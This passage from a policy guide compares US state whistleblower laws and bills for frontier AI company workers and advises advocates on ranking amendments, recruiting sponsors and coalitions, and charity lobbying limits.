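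| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Employees | Specific and substantial threat to the public or a minor | Reasonable belief | One state office, in writing |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | Employees, officers, contractors, unpaid advisers | More than 100 people or over $1 billion | Anything but a knowing falsehood | Federal and state authorities |

The second table shows what happens if the company retaliates.

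| Law or bill | Who can enforce it | Proof | Money | Contracts that silence workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Worker | Employer must justify itself by clear and convincing evidence | Damages, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000 | Prohibits them |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Attorney general | No special rule | Up to $1,000 per violation, to the state | Prohibits contracts that allow punishment for reports |
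| Illinois SB 315 and general act | Worker, under the general act | No special rule in SB 315 | General act's remedies only | Prohibits them |
| New York section 740 | Worker, within two years | Employer may show other grounds | Lost pay, penalty up to $10,000, punitive damages if wilful | No rule |
| Colorado HB25-1212 | Worker | No special rule | Lost pay or $10,000, whichever is more; punitive damages | Voids them |
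| Utah HB 286 | Worker | Worker proves the link on the ordinary standard | Double back pay, damages | Prohibits them |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Worker, within 90 days | Worker must prove an intended report by clear and convincing evidence | Lost pay, damages; fine up to $500, to the state | No rule |

Connecticut's wording has a flaw. The act, as the Connecticut General Assembly passed it, forbids a frontier developer to have any rule, policy or contract that lets it punish a covered employee for a report, but does not expressly forbid the punishment itself. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), a staff summary for legislators, describes the section as a ban on disciplining whistleblowers. A court might well agree, since a practice of dismissing people could count as a policy. But a company that dismissed one researcher, and had no such rule in its handbook,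 could argue that it had not broken the law. Adding "or retaliate against" to the text would remove that argument.

Illinois has the opposite problem, a clear ban on retaliation with no means of enforcement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of SB 53's whistleblower section but omits the rules on proof, court orders and legal fees. It sets no penalty for retaliation and gives employees no right to sue. The state's older Whistleblower Act does let employees sue, and it protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger. Mostly because of that law, Illinois employees can report more than Californians can.

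SB 315 also appears to contain a cross-reference error. It exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests but identifies them as reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. Other exemptions may cover the reports anyway, but the error would be easy for a legislator to fix, and asking for the correction helps a group earn a reputation for reading bills carefully.

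### How SB 53 works

SB 53 leaves a frontier developer's staff with two levels of protection. The general rule in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (on FindLaw) protects every employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. Section 1107.1 (also on FindLaw) also protects covered employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken, provided they report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

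Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the courts may have to decide how many people that includes. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, resulting in loss of property. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because they help to prevent such incidents, while a narrow reading would cover only the people who handle catastrophic risk. Illinois left property loss out of its version, so a security engineer there has a weaker claim to be covered.

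Contractors have neither level of protection. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. Section 1102.5 may also protect some contractors, because its definition of "employer" includes certain "client employers", broadly businesses that obtain workers through a labour contractor. A tester who is placed at an AI company by a staffing agency may be able to hold that company to the general rule, though only for reports of violations.

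A covered employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order, such as one restoring her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from using their rights, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. These provisions are strong and matter more than the $10,000 general penalty, which goes to the worker but is too small to deter a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI expects workers' own lawsuits for damages to be a better deterrent.

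It is less clear what happens after someone makes a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 can therefore protect a person for warning an office that is unable to act. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.law), the attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from 1 January 2027. This information should at least show whether anyone is making them.

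### Warnings before harm

Commentators disagree about whether SB 53 protects people who warn of a danger before it causes harm. Winshell concluded in an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press that it mostly does not, because apart from predictions of catastrophe, it protects employees only once a safety problem has caused injury or death. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law as letting covered employees report catastrophic risks before they cause concrete harm.

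The text supports the Institute because the relevant language does not require an injury. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". "Pose" is in the present tense, and a danger exists before it hurts anyone. The danger must be one "resulting from a catastrophic risk", which section 1107 defines as "a foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or damage.

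Winshell's reading seems to come from the list of critical safety incidents, where three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened. But section 1107 uses that list to define which employees are covered, and it does not limit what they may report. The list affects the content of reports only indirectly, because developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, and an employee who reports a failure to do so will usually be writing after the harm.

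He is right on a narrower point. If a danger falls below the catastrophic threshold, SB 53 protects a warning only when the company has also broken a law. A risk of deaths meets the threshold only if more than fifty people could die in a single incident, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told Winshell that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That goes too far, since the law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but the Institute for Law & AI also expects a bar this hard to calculate to discourage people. An advocate can accurately tell a legislator that SB 53 covers early warnings of catastrophe but not of smaller disasters.

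### Two workers in two states

A developer hires a chemist as an independent contractor for three months to red-team a model, which means trying to make it misbehave. She gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent and tells her supervisor, who replies that the company will release the model anyway. She writes to the state attorney general, and the company ends her contract.

In California she has no claim under either section, even if she found a plain violation of SB 53, because both protect only employees.

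She qualifies in New York. She needs a reasonable belief that the company's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger, and her test results should support that belief. Section 740 normally requires workers to give the employer a chance to fix the problem before they go to a public body, and she has done that. She has two years to sue and can have a jury decide. However, her lost pay may amount to only a few weeks of fees, the penalty is capped at $10,000, and punitive damages require wilful, malicious or wanton conduct. For short contracts, Colorado's guaranteed minimum of $10,000 would have been more useful than back pay. If she had worked for an outside evaluation firm, section 740 would probably have given her no claim against the developer, because the developer would not have been her employer.

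Suppose an engineer who is a permanent employee maintains the servers where the company stores model weights. She discovers that a departing colleague could copy the weights unnoticed, and her managers postpone the fix for six months.

SB 53 gives her two possible routes. To report the flaw as a danger, she must be a covered employee, which is uncertain, and she must connect the flaw to a catastrophe. The definition would cover a thief who used the model for expert help with a biological weapon, but not one who directed it to attack a bank, because a human would be in charge. She could instead report a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if the company's framework describes access controls that do not exist, any employee may report the discrepancy. She should read the framework before she writes to anyone. She should also be careful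 with technical detail, because section 1102.5 does not protect employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, although section 1107.1 contains no such exception.

The engineer is more likely to qualify for protection in New York, where neither her job title nor the number of likely victims matters, than in California. She still has to show a danger to public health or safety, so a theft that would only cost the company money is not enough. If she does qualify, she is less likely to win at trial than in California, because Section 740 lets the employer defend itself by showing that it had other grounds for its action, without requiring clear and convincing evidence.

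### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's standards

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, has published a fuller set of standards in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to improve a pending federal bill, but most of its standards work equally well in a state bill. The baseline covers former employees and contractors, reports of substantial danger, and both internal and external channels, with a reasonable-belief standard. It also includes SB 53's two-step approach to proof, full compensation and a generous deadline for suing. The standards would protect people who help a colleague make a report and people who refuse an unlawful order. New York already protects workers who refuse to take part in a dangerous practice, while California's general rule protects a refusal only if the practice is illegal.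 The standards would also ban retaliation that affects immigration or visa status, and New York already counts a threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation.

Several of their proposals go beyond anything in the seven texts:

- The law would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include the staff of outside evaluation firms.
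- Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Remedies would expressly include equity, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled.
- Companies could not use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements even to discourage a report.
- Fines would reach 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. That is 500 times California's maximum.
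- Going public would be protected conduct when other routes had failed or were futile, or when the danger was imminent and serious.

Their best evidence concerns which workers a law covers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. AI companies use contractors and outside testers for safety work, so a bill that protects only direct employees could easily leave a similar gap.

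The main support for the other proposals is that existing statutes already contain something similar. This is a useful answer to a legislator who calls a clause radical, but it does not show how many more people would speak up if the clause became law.

### The case for narrower coverage

Some arguments against broad coverage come from supporters of these bills. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, many more might use the protections unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the labs' fear of losing trade secrets.

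The secrecy concern is weaker than it sounds, because all of the AI texts that list recipients limit them to officials and people inside the company. A bill can also address the concern directly, as Colorado's did when a committee added a clause saying that the bill did not permit any disclosure that federal trade-secret law prohibits. Federal law already exempts confidential reports of suspected violations to government officials, so the clause would do little to weaken protection for those reports. It could weaken protection more for someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

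The objection that these laws encourage opportunistic claims is harder to dismiss. An employee who expects a bad review could file a report to make firing them riskier for the company, and both SB 53's rule on proof and the proposed 90-day presumption would strengthen that incentive. New York's law and Utah's bill address this by letting a court order a worker whose claim has no basis to pay the employer's legal fees, though this may also frighten honest workers whose cases are hard to win. New York has covered contractors and dangers that break no law since January 2022, so counting the baseless claims there would be a first test of whether broad coverage invites abuse.

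In Connecticut, CBIA complained that AI rules duplicate existing law. That complaint is strongest in Illinois, where the general whistleblower act already covers reports of dangers, and weakest in California, where the general whistleblower rule does not. Duplication can also harm workers. If a new law protects only a few of them, a company may argue that the legislature meant to exclude the rest. A savings clause, which preserves workers' rights under other laws, blocks that argument. SB 53, SB 315 and the Colorado and Michigan bills all contain one.

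Supporters can answer some objections by citing the bill's text. Michael McReynolds, who testified for Colorado's governor and the state's technology office, argued that the definition of a foundation model could include many harmless applications, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. But the bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a single model, and workers could report only a legal violation, a substantial risk or a misleading statement about safety.

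### Paying whistleblowers

At best, protection makes up for what a whistleblower loses, but some laws also offer a reward. California considered this for privacy law in 2026, when Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced AB 2021, the Whistleblower Protection and Privacy Act. The state's privacy agency sponsored the bill and announced it on 24 February (CalPrivacy, 2026). The agency's board had first discussed such a programme in late 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement* (2026).

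Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First-Of-Its-Kind Incentives And Protections For Privacy Whistleblowers* reports that under AB 2021, a whistleblower whose complaint led to a fine would receive between 15% and 33% of it, depending on the value of the information and the help given. The whistleblower would need a private lawyer, and the agency could charge the company an extra penalty to pay for one. Employees, contractors and agents could also sue over retaliation within three years. These retaliation protections covered more people than SB 53's, although both drew on the same expert report on frontier AI.

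The bill almost certainly died. The last action listed in LegiScan's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2026) is a referral to two Assembly committees on 2 March. Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026), a November review of the finished session, highlights four bills the governor signed and one he vetoed, and this bill is not among them.

Awards would help AI workers less than one might expect from the percentages. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the same formula would yield awards of $150,000 to $330,000, while Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. A danger that breaks no law leads to no fine, and so no award. Awards also make it easier to believe that whistleblowers are opportunists. They make sense in a state with large fines for clear violations. Frontier AI law may one day fit that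 description, but a first bill can do without awards.

### Ranking the requests

It is better for a group to rank its requests before the first meeting with a bill's sponsor. If it presents fifteen requests as equally important, the sponsor will tend to choose the ones that are easiest to grant.

Advocates can test a bill by checking how it and the state's existing law would together treat a contract tester, an engineer outside the safety team and a member of the safety team. For each worker, they can note the first clause that excludes the worker or leaves them without a remedy. They can then consider, for each possible amendment, what happens if legislators refuse it.

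A request is essential if refusal would leave a likely witness with no usable protection, or leave workers worse off than before. The group should be willing to withdraw its support for the bill if an essential request is refused, so in practice it should have no more than about four. A request is tradeable if it helps workers but they could manage without it, and if opponents dislike it enough to give something in return for dropping it. A request is desirable if it would improve the law but is not worth a fight. The ranking might look like this in a state whose general law, like California's, protects only employees who report violations.

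| Request | Rank | Wording to start from, and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rights stay intact | Essential | SB 53's savings clause; no fallback |
| Retaliation is illegal, and the worker can sue | Essential | Colorado's right to sue; fall back on the remedies in the state's general whistleblower law |
| Workers may report dangers that break no law | Essential | New York's "substantial and specific danger"; fall back on a catastrophic threshold |
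| Contractors who test models count | Essential | Colorado's "worker"; fall back on Michigan's contractors who work on critical risk |
| Employer must justify itself by clear and convincing evidence | Tradeable | SB 53; fall back on the ordinary standard, with the burden still on the employer |
| Remedies include equity | Tradeable | The AI Whistleblower Initiative's proposal; fall back on "other remuneration", as in New York |
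| Punitive damages | Tradeable | Colorado; fall back on double back pay, as in Utah |
| Fines tied to revenue, protection for going public, awards | Desirable | Drop at the first serious objection |

The ranking depends on the state. New York has already enacted the provisions in the second, third and fourth rows, so the best request there is probably an anonymous internal channel.

It also helps to prepare concessions that wouldn't hurt any of the three test workers, such as Colorado's trade-secret clause. Another is in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025), which a committee member withdrew. It would have let a developer satisfy Colorado's law by complying with an equivalent or stricter law elsewhere. That partly answers the complaint, reported by TSS Colorado, that the state would be alone in offering such strong protection. The concession is safe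 only if "equivalent" refers to the whole law, including who qualifies. Otherwise, a company could comply with SB 53 and owe Colorado's contractors nothing.

The hardest judgement in the table is the fourth row, which treats contractor coverage as something not to trade away. A group applying it would have had to withdraw its support from SB 53, which gave some Californian employees their first protection for reporting a danger at an AI company even when no law was broken. An advocate could reasonably give up contractor coverage and plan to seek it in a later session. But that chance may never come, while other legislatures copy the text in the meantime. Connecticut and Illinois both adopted SB 53's definition of a covered employee almost unchanged, and that definition does not include contractors.

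## Assembling legislators and advocacy groups

Once a group has ranked its requests, it needs a legislator to file them, enough votes to pass them and other organisations to support them publicly. It should approach legislators before other organisations, because if groups publicly endorse a clause that the sponsor then refuses to file, they must either back down or begin the campaign by criticising their own bill.

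Colorado's HB25-1212 is an unusually clear example of the whole sequence. It was a stand-alone bill, so nobody lobbied on it because of unrelated provisions, and Colorado requires lobbyists to disclose which bills they work on, whom they represent, and which side they take.

### Finding sponsors

A sponsor's party and committee seat probably matter more than anything a coalition can add later. The best figures come from Congress. *Prioritized Interests*, a political science dissertation (Lorenz 2017), covers 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014 on which interest groups had taken known positions. Committees amended or sent on about half the bills whose sponsors belonged to the majority party and sat on the relevant committee, but only about 10% (147 of 1,460) of bills with minority-party sponsors. In a statistical model that accounts for the support and opposition each bill attracted, a committee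 seat multiplies the odds for a majority-party sponsor's bill by about 3.6.

Some of that gap must exist because committee members tend to write bills they know their committee wants. Still, an advocate with extra time should spend it on getting the right sponsor. The number of cosponsors, which campaigns often advertise, made no consistent difference in Lorenz's data.

HB25-1212 had two House sponsors. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, had co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Matt Soper, a Republican, had sponsored a law, backed by Governor Polis, that created $148 million in incentives and loan-loss funding for quantum computing, according to TSS Colorado. Soper's record makes it hard to portray him as an enemy of technology, but a Denver Democrat on the committee still asked whether the bill would undo the benefits of the state's federal designation as a quantum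 hub, and she voted against it.

Soper and six Democrats voted for the bill in committee, and the two other Republicans who voted opposed it, so it would have passed the committee without him. In a legislature that Democrats control, a Republican sponsor mostly changes how people describe a bill. In a Republican-controlled legislature such as Utah's or Tennessee's, a campaign would need a Republican sponsor.

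The bill also needed a sponsor in the second chamber. The version the Colorado General Assembly (2025) printed in February listed no Senate sponsor. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Bill Detail* later listed Senator Cutter, a Democrat. Colorado's session ended 85 days after the bill was introduced, which left little time to recruit a senator.

### Counting the committee

To count votes on a committee, an advocate records what each member has promised and who heard the promise. A friendly conversation is not a promise. The bill's sponsor should ask colleagues directly, because members are often more polite to lobbyists than to each other.

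Advocates need to count votes on each amendment as well as on the bill. HB25-1212 left the House Judiciary Committee by a comfortable margin, but the amendment that limited "risk to public safety" to death, bodily injury or property damage passed by one vote. If one of the five members who backed it had voted the other way, the bill would have reached the floor with "risk" undefined, making it easy for the business lobby to attack.

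According to Law Week Colorado, Representative Yara Zokaie, a Democrat, objected that the amendment defined risk too narrowly but then voted for the bill. She wanted the definition to also include financial harm and privacy violations. Recording her simply as a supporter would have left out her objection to the change, which was meant to make the bill easier to pass.

### What each side argued

The sponsors said the bill would apply to only about ten companies. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver who spoke for himself, argued for protecting workers who report dangers that break no law. He contrasted AI with the chemical industry, where a worker can usually point to a broken regulation. Jennifer Gibson co-founded Psst, an organisation that helps tech workers who want to speak out. She told the committee that her clients lose income and future prospects, and that legal protection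 can determine whether an insider comes forward.

Michael McReynolds, testifying for Governor Polis, argued that Colorado already protected whistleblowers. He said Polis feared that the bill's large damage awards would lead AI companies to leave the state. According to McReynolds, the state's tech sector provided 300,000 jobs and $125 billion in revenue.

The first argument is weak. TSS Colorado explains that the existing protections concern health and safety within a workplace, so they would not help an engineer worried about the public. The argument about relocation is harder to dismiss. The bill would have cost a company little unless the company punished a whistleblower, but corporate lawyers take the risk of punitive damages seriously, and a company could avoid the law by doing its model research elsewhere. Press accounts of the hearing do not mention McReynolds giving an example of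 a firm that had moved for such a reason.

Business groups objected most to the private right of action. Meghan Dollar of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted an administrative process instead of lawsuits. She and Melanie Layton of TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of large suits over small failures, such as a missed monthly update to a worker who had made a report. They had some grounds, because the original bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, would have let an aggrieved worker sue over "a violation of the bill", whatever the violation. The sponsors could have addressed this by allowing damages for retaliation but only a court order for a late update.

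TechNet and the Chamber also asked for delay. Both sat on a task force that was revising the 2024 discrimination law, and they wanted the task force to finish before legislators added more rules. That law covers decisions about matters such as jobs and loans and hardly overlaps with whistleblowing, but waiting for the task force is a convenient reason for legislators to put off a vote they would rather not take.

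### Recruiting groups that differ

In a 2012 article on coalitions that lobby federal agencies, the political scientists Nelson and Yackee distinguished technical from political information, according to Judge-Lord's *List of Key Terms*. Roughly, officials learn what a rule would do from technical information and who cares about it from political information. A coalition needs people who can supply each kind.

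HB25-1212 had plenty of technical witnesses. In addition to testimony from Bliss and Gibson, the committee received *Written Testimony of Michelle Nie* (Nie, 2025), from a researcher who had studied whistleblower protection at AI companies and worked on projects for the State of Colorado. The work for Colorado matters because legislators tend to discount experts from out of state. In *Written Testimony of Beth Rudden, CEO of Bast AI*, Rudden supported the bill as the head of an AI company that it would not have covered.

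Political support was weaker at that stage. Most groups with members in the districts joined after the hearing, and no frontier developer or business association ever registered in support. Gibson could describe her clients' experience, but the press accounts do not mention a former employee of a frontier lab speaking in person.

Advocates can list the legislators whose votes are uncertain and ask which organisation each would call before voting. In Colorado, one candidate was the state's association of police chiefs, which registered as "monitoring" a week after the bill's introduction and never took a side. The sponsors were describing AI models that could help people attack infrastructure or build weapons, and a police association would have had an authority on that subject that unions and AI safety groups lack, particularly with Republicans.

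### Who registered, and when

Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* reproduces the state's lobbying register for HB25-1212. Ten organisations opposed the bill, seven supported it and nine monitored it. Counting entries instead, which gives 41 opposed and 14 in support, is misleading because a lobbying firm and its individual partners can each appear for one client. The table combines two names that appear to belong to one cable association and gives the earliest date on which each organisation registered its final position.

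| Final position | Before the committee vote on 4 March 2025 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting (7) | Secure AI Project (14 Feb), Encode AI (25 Feb), Colorado AFL-CIO (28 Feb) | ACLU of Colorado (13 Mar), Teamsters Local 455 (14 Mar), Colorado Education Association (17 Mar), AFT Colorado (24 Mar) |
| Opposing (10) | TechNet and United Airlines (1 Feb), Colorado Competitive Council (18 Feb), Colorado Chamber of Commerce (20 Feb), Colorado Technology Association and Colorado Bankers Association (24 Feb), Denver Metro Chamber (25 Feb), Comcast (27 Feb), Douglas County Business Alliance (2 Mar) | Cable association (6 Mar) |
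| Monitoring (9) | RELX (14 Feb), police chiefs (18 Feb), US Chamber of Commerce (25 Feb), Pinnacol Assurance (26 Feb), TikTok (28 Feb), Google (3 Mar) | Apple (11 Mar), Westminster Chamber (3 Apr), Amazon (7 Apr) |

Nine of the ten opponents had registered before the committee voted, compared with three of the seven supporters. Three of the four labour organisations registered after the vote. The dates are approximate. TechNet and United Airlines have start dates ten days before the bill's introduction, which may mark the beginning of a reporting month.

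Most of the opponents had no obvious stake in the bill. Rutinel had told the committee that it would not affect industries that do not train foundation models, such as banking, yet the bankers, a cable company and an airline opposed it. They may have feared the precedent of a new right to sue employers. Some of them also shared lobbyists, so they could coordinate with very little effort. Layton, who testified for TechNet, was registered for the bankers as well, and one firm represented both Comcast and the Denver Metro Chamber.

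Of the companies that the bill was about, Google, Amazon and Apple only monitored it, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the register. A company that does not want to oppose whistleblower protection in its own name can leave that to a trade association.

The register can also show supporters early on which groups may come to oppose a bill. The bankers' association began monitoring the bill on 14 February and switched to opposing it on 24 February, and Comcast made the same change over thirteen days. Before they switched, a supporter could have called both, explained who the bill covered and asked what wording would keep them neutral. It is unclear whether anyone did.

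### Why the bill died

The late arrival of labour support does not explain HB25-1212's failure well. The unions registered too late for the committee stage, when the bill's coalition was smallest, but the bill passed committee anyway. The last union registered on 24 March, more than six weeks before Colorado Legislative Council Staff recorded the bill as "deemed lost" on 8 May. That was in good time for the floor, where the House kept postponing debate.

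Earlier support might still have helped. A larger committee majority, or Republican votes besides Soper's, could have persuaded House leaders that the bill was worth floor time. But registration dates don't show how hard anyone worked, what they said in private, or whether legislators listened. The causation may even run the other way, since unions with hundreds of bills to follow often wait until one clears a committee before taking a position.

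The register also leaves out the most powerful opponent, the governor's office. Polis publicly opposed the bill from the first hearing, and union endorsements did not change his position. The prospect of a veto had kept Connecticut's SB 2 from a House vote, and it seems the most likely explanation for the delays in Colorado too. However, the official record gives no reason for them, and a sponsor can also ask for a postponement to avoid losing a vote.

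Other factors may have contributed. Some Democrats, like Zokaie, thought the bill did too little, while others worried about jobs. The session also included a fight over SB25-318, an AI consumer protection bill. The Colorado General Assembly's record of one hearing shows that the majority leader, Senator Rodriguez, presented that bill and the Colorado Technology Association testified against it. Cost can be ruled out, because the final fiscal note put state spending on HB25-1212 at zero.

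### Do large or varied coalitions win more?

Coalitions of all kinds often fail. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns did not change policy. Advocates of a new law are at a disadvantage because their opponents win if nothing happens.

Lorenz's dissertation has the most detailed evidence on whom to recruit. He sorted the organisations lobbying on each bill by industry or cause, using 430 categories, so three drug companies count as one kind of interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He then subtracted the number of kinds opposing each bill from the number supporting it and compared the difference with what the committee did.

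An increase in the variety of interests supporting a bill, from one standard deviation below the average to one above, was associated with a 9.3% higher predicted probability that a committee would take it up. The same increase in the number of organisations was associated with a 10.8% lower probability, and campaign contributions made no reliable difference. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrates the result with the 2017 tax cuts, which had fewer supporters than opponents, but whose supporters represented more kinds of interest.

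The finding that larger coalitions do worse needs care, because adding a supporting group changes several quantities in his model at once. It increases the size of the supporting side and the total number of groups, and makes the contest either closer or more lopsided. His coefficients can be added up to estimate the effect of a single new supporter, on a logarithmic scale where 0.02 means about 2% better odds.

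| Effect of one more supporter | Opponents more numerous | Supporters more numerous |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting side is larger | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| More groups lobby on the bill | +0.022 | +0.022 |
| Contest is closer, or more lopsided | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| **Total for a familiar kind of group** | **+0.024** | **−0.012** |
| Group brings a new industry or cause | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| **Total for a new kind of group** | **+0.057** | **+0.021** |

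HB25-1212's supporters were outnumbered, so by this arithmetic almost any recruit would have helped a little, and a new kind of group would have helped more than twice as much as another AI safety organisation. But these effects are tiny. For a majority-party sponsor, a seat on the committee has an effect of 1.28 on the same scale, as much as about 22 new kinds of supporter. The headline figure of 9.3% corresponds to a difference of about 18 industries and causes, more than a state AI whistleblower bill is likely to attract.

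The finding also may not carry over to a state like Colorado. Lorenz found the effect when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, but could not detect it when one party controlled both. In 2025, Democrats controlled both Colorado's legislature and its governorship. Lorenz also studied whether committees take up bills, but Colorado's constitution requires committees to consider every bill they receive, so the hard choices about time come later, on the floor. Bills with varied support may also simply be better or vaguer than other bills, which could explain the effect.

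HB25-1212 does not fit the theory. On a rough count, its supporters represented two kinds of interest when the committee voted (AI safety and labour), while its opponents represented five (general business, technology, banking, cable and airlines), yet the committee passed the bill. By late March, civil liberties, teachers' and transport workers' groups had brought the supporters to five as well, but the bill got no further. One bill cannot refute a pattern found in thousands, but a varied coalition is unlikely to overcome a governor's opposition.

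Most research on federal agencies suggests that diverse coalitions have more influence. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied jointly signed comments on nearly 350 proposed rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but did not favour coalitions for being bipartisan. Nelson and Yackee's article is also often cited as evidence that diversity helps. Dodyk, in *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, lists it with four later studies as evidence that coalitions are effective when their members are diverse and the issue is prominent. However, agency officials do not need votes, so these results apply less easily to a legislature than Lorenz's do.

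A long list of signatures can also represent less independent support than it seems. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* notes that a few large organisations often mobilise the others, a pattern that Nelson and Yackee had documented. Legislators' staff know this, so a union local will persuade them more by sending a member to talk about her own work than by signing somebody else's letter.

### Putting the agreement in writing

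Groups that support the same bill often want it for different reasons, and these differences become clear when the sponsor offers to weaken it. AI safety groups care most that employees at a few companies can warn of catastrophe, so they can accept a narrow law if that helps it pass. Whistleblower and privacy organisations have clients in every industry, who may be hurt later if other states copy a weak statute. In California, Encode co-sponsored the narrow SB 53, while Oakland Privacy criticised how little it covered.

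The divide is not always that clear. In Colorado, the ACLU, the Teamsters local and both teachers' unions registered as supporters after the committee had narrowed the definition of risk, and none of the seven supporting organisations is shown changing sides. It is unclear whether they would have kept supporting the bill if the sponsors had given up the right to sue. Rutinel and Soper had promised to keep negotiating, and the Chamber wanted that right removed more than anything else.

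Groups should settle such questions before the first hearing, while nobody is angry. A page is enough, and it might cover these points:

- The sponsor decides what to file, and one named person speaks for the groups when the sponsor's office calls about an amendment.
- Each group speaks to the press only for itself unless the others have approved the words.
- The groups list the changes that would end their support, such as losing the right to sue or the protection for dangers that break no law. Each group marks its own, because they will not all choose the same ones.
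- A group that wants to withdraw tells the sponsor and the other groups at least a day before it tells anyone else. It may then become neutral or opposed, and may explain why.
- If a change arrives too late for consultation, the named person may accept anything not on the list.

The third point will cause the most argument, and it is the most worth arguing about. A sponsor who knows that the AFL-CIO will leave the coalition if the bill drops the right to sue can truthfully tell the Chamber so. Groups sometimes prefer to keep their limits vague to stay flexible, but the sponsor may then trade away something essential without realising it.

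The agreement should also allow for legislators who become advocates themselves, because they will not wait for nonprofits to approve their talking points. A state representative who persuades three colleagues helps a bill more than most organisations do. Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, found that coalitions lobbying federal agencies succeeded more often when they mobilised more members of Congress, but that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

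### How much a charity may lobby

Many potential coalition members are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which can lobby within limits, but some refuse to join because they believe they cannot lobby at all. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, which is hard to measure. Most charities can choose a clearer test by making the 501(h) election, which requires filing the one-page Form 5768 during the tax year in which the election is to apply.

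IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the limits. A charity may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $1.2 million a year, the calculation is:

20% × $500,000 + 15% × $500,000 + 10% × $200,000 = $100,000 + $75,000 + $20,000 = $195,000

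At most a quarter of that may go to grassroots lobbying, according to a June 2026 paper by Political Law Briefing. Here the cap is $48,750. Direct lobbying means giving legislators or their staff a view on specific legislation, as in a letter to the Judiciary Committee. Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to do so, as in an advertisement that asks readers to call their representative. Venable's *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000) warns that identifying the legislators who will vote on a bill can be enough to turn a public message into a call to action.

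Staff time is usually the largest cost. According to Venable, the total must include pay for researching, drafting and reviewing a lobbying communication, plus a share of overheads. Suppose the $1.2 million charity employs a lawyer who costs it $150,000 a year with overheads and spends 60% of her time on state bills, which uses $90,000. A contract lobbyist at $60,000 brings the total to $150,000, leaving $45,000 for all other lobbying, including advertising. A guide to existing whistleblower rights, written for workers and used by them, would not count because its main purpose is not lobbying.

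A charity that exceeds the limit in one year pays a tax of 25% of the excess, so spending $215,000 against a $195,000 limit would cost it $5,000. It can lose its tax exemption for excessive lobbying over a four-year period, but not for exceeding the limit in a single year.

The test counts money, so unpaid work uses up none of the allowance. This is one more reason to recruit academics and former employees who will testify in their own time. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) notes that private foundations pay a prohibitive tax on any lobbying expenditure, so a foundation that funds AI safety work will normally stay off the coalition's letters. Unions and trade associations have no cap on their lobbying, so in Colorado the AFL-CIO and the Chamber of Commerce could both spend as much as they liked on HB25-1212.

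## Letters, testimony and briefings for legislators

Once a coalition has agreed on what it wants, it has to reach legislators while they can still act on it. The committee employee who writes the bill analysis, which members receive before the hearing, often reads letters more closely than any legislator does. California's SB 53 has an unusually full record of these analyses, along with letters from both sides.

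### What to send, and when

| Instrument | Main reader | When it must arrive | Purpose |
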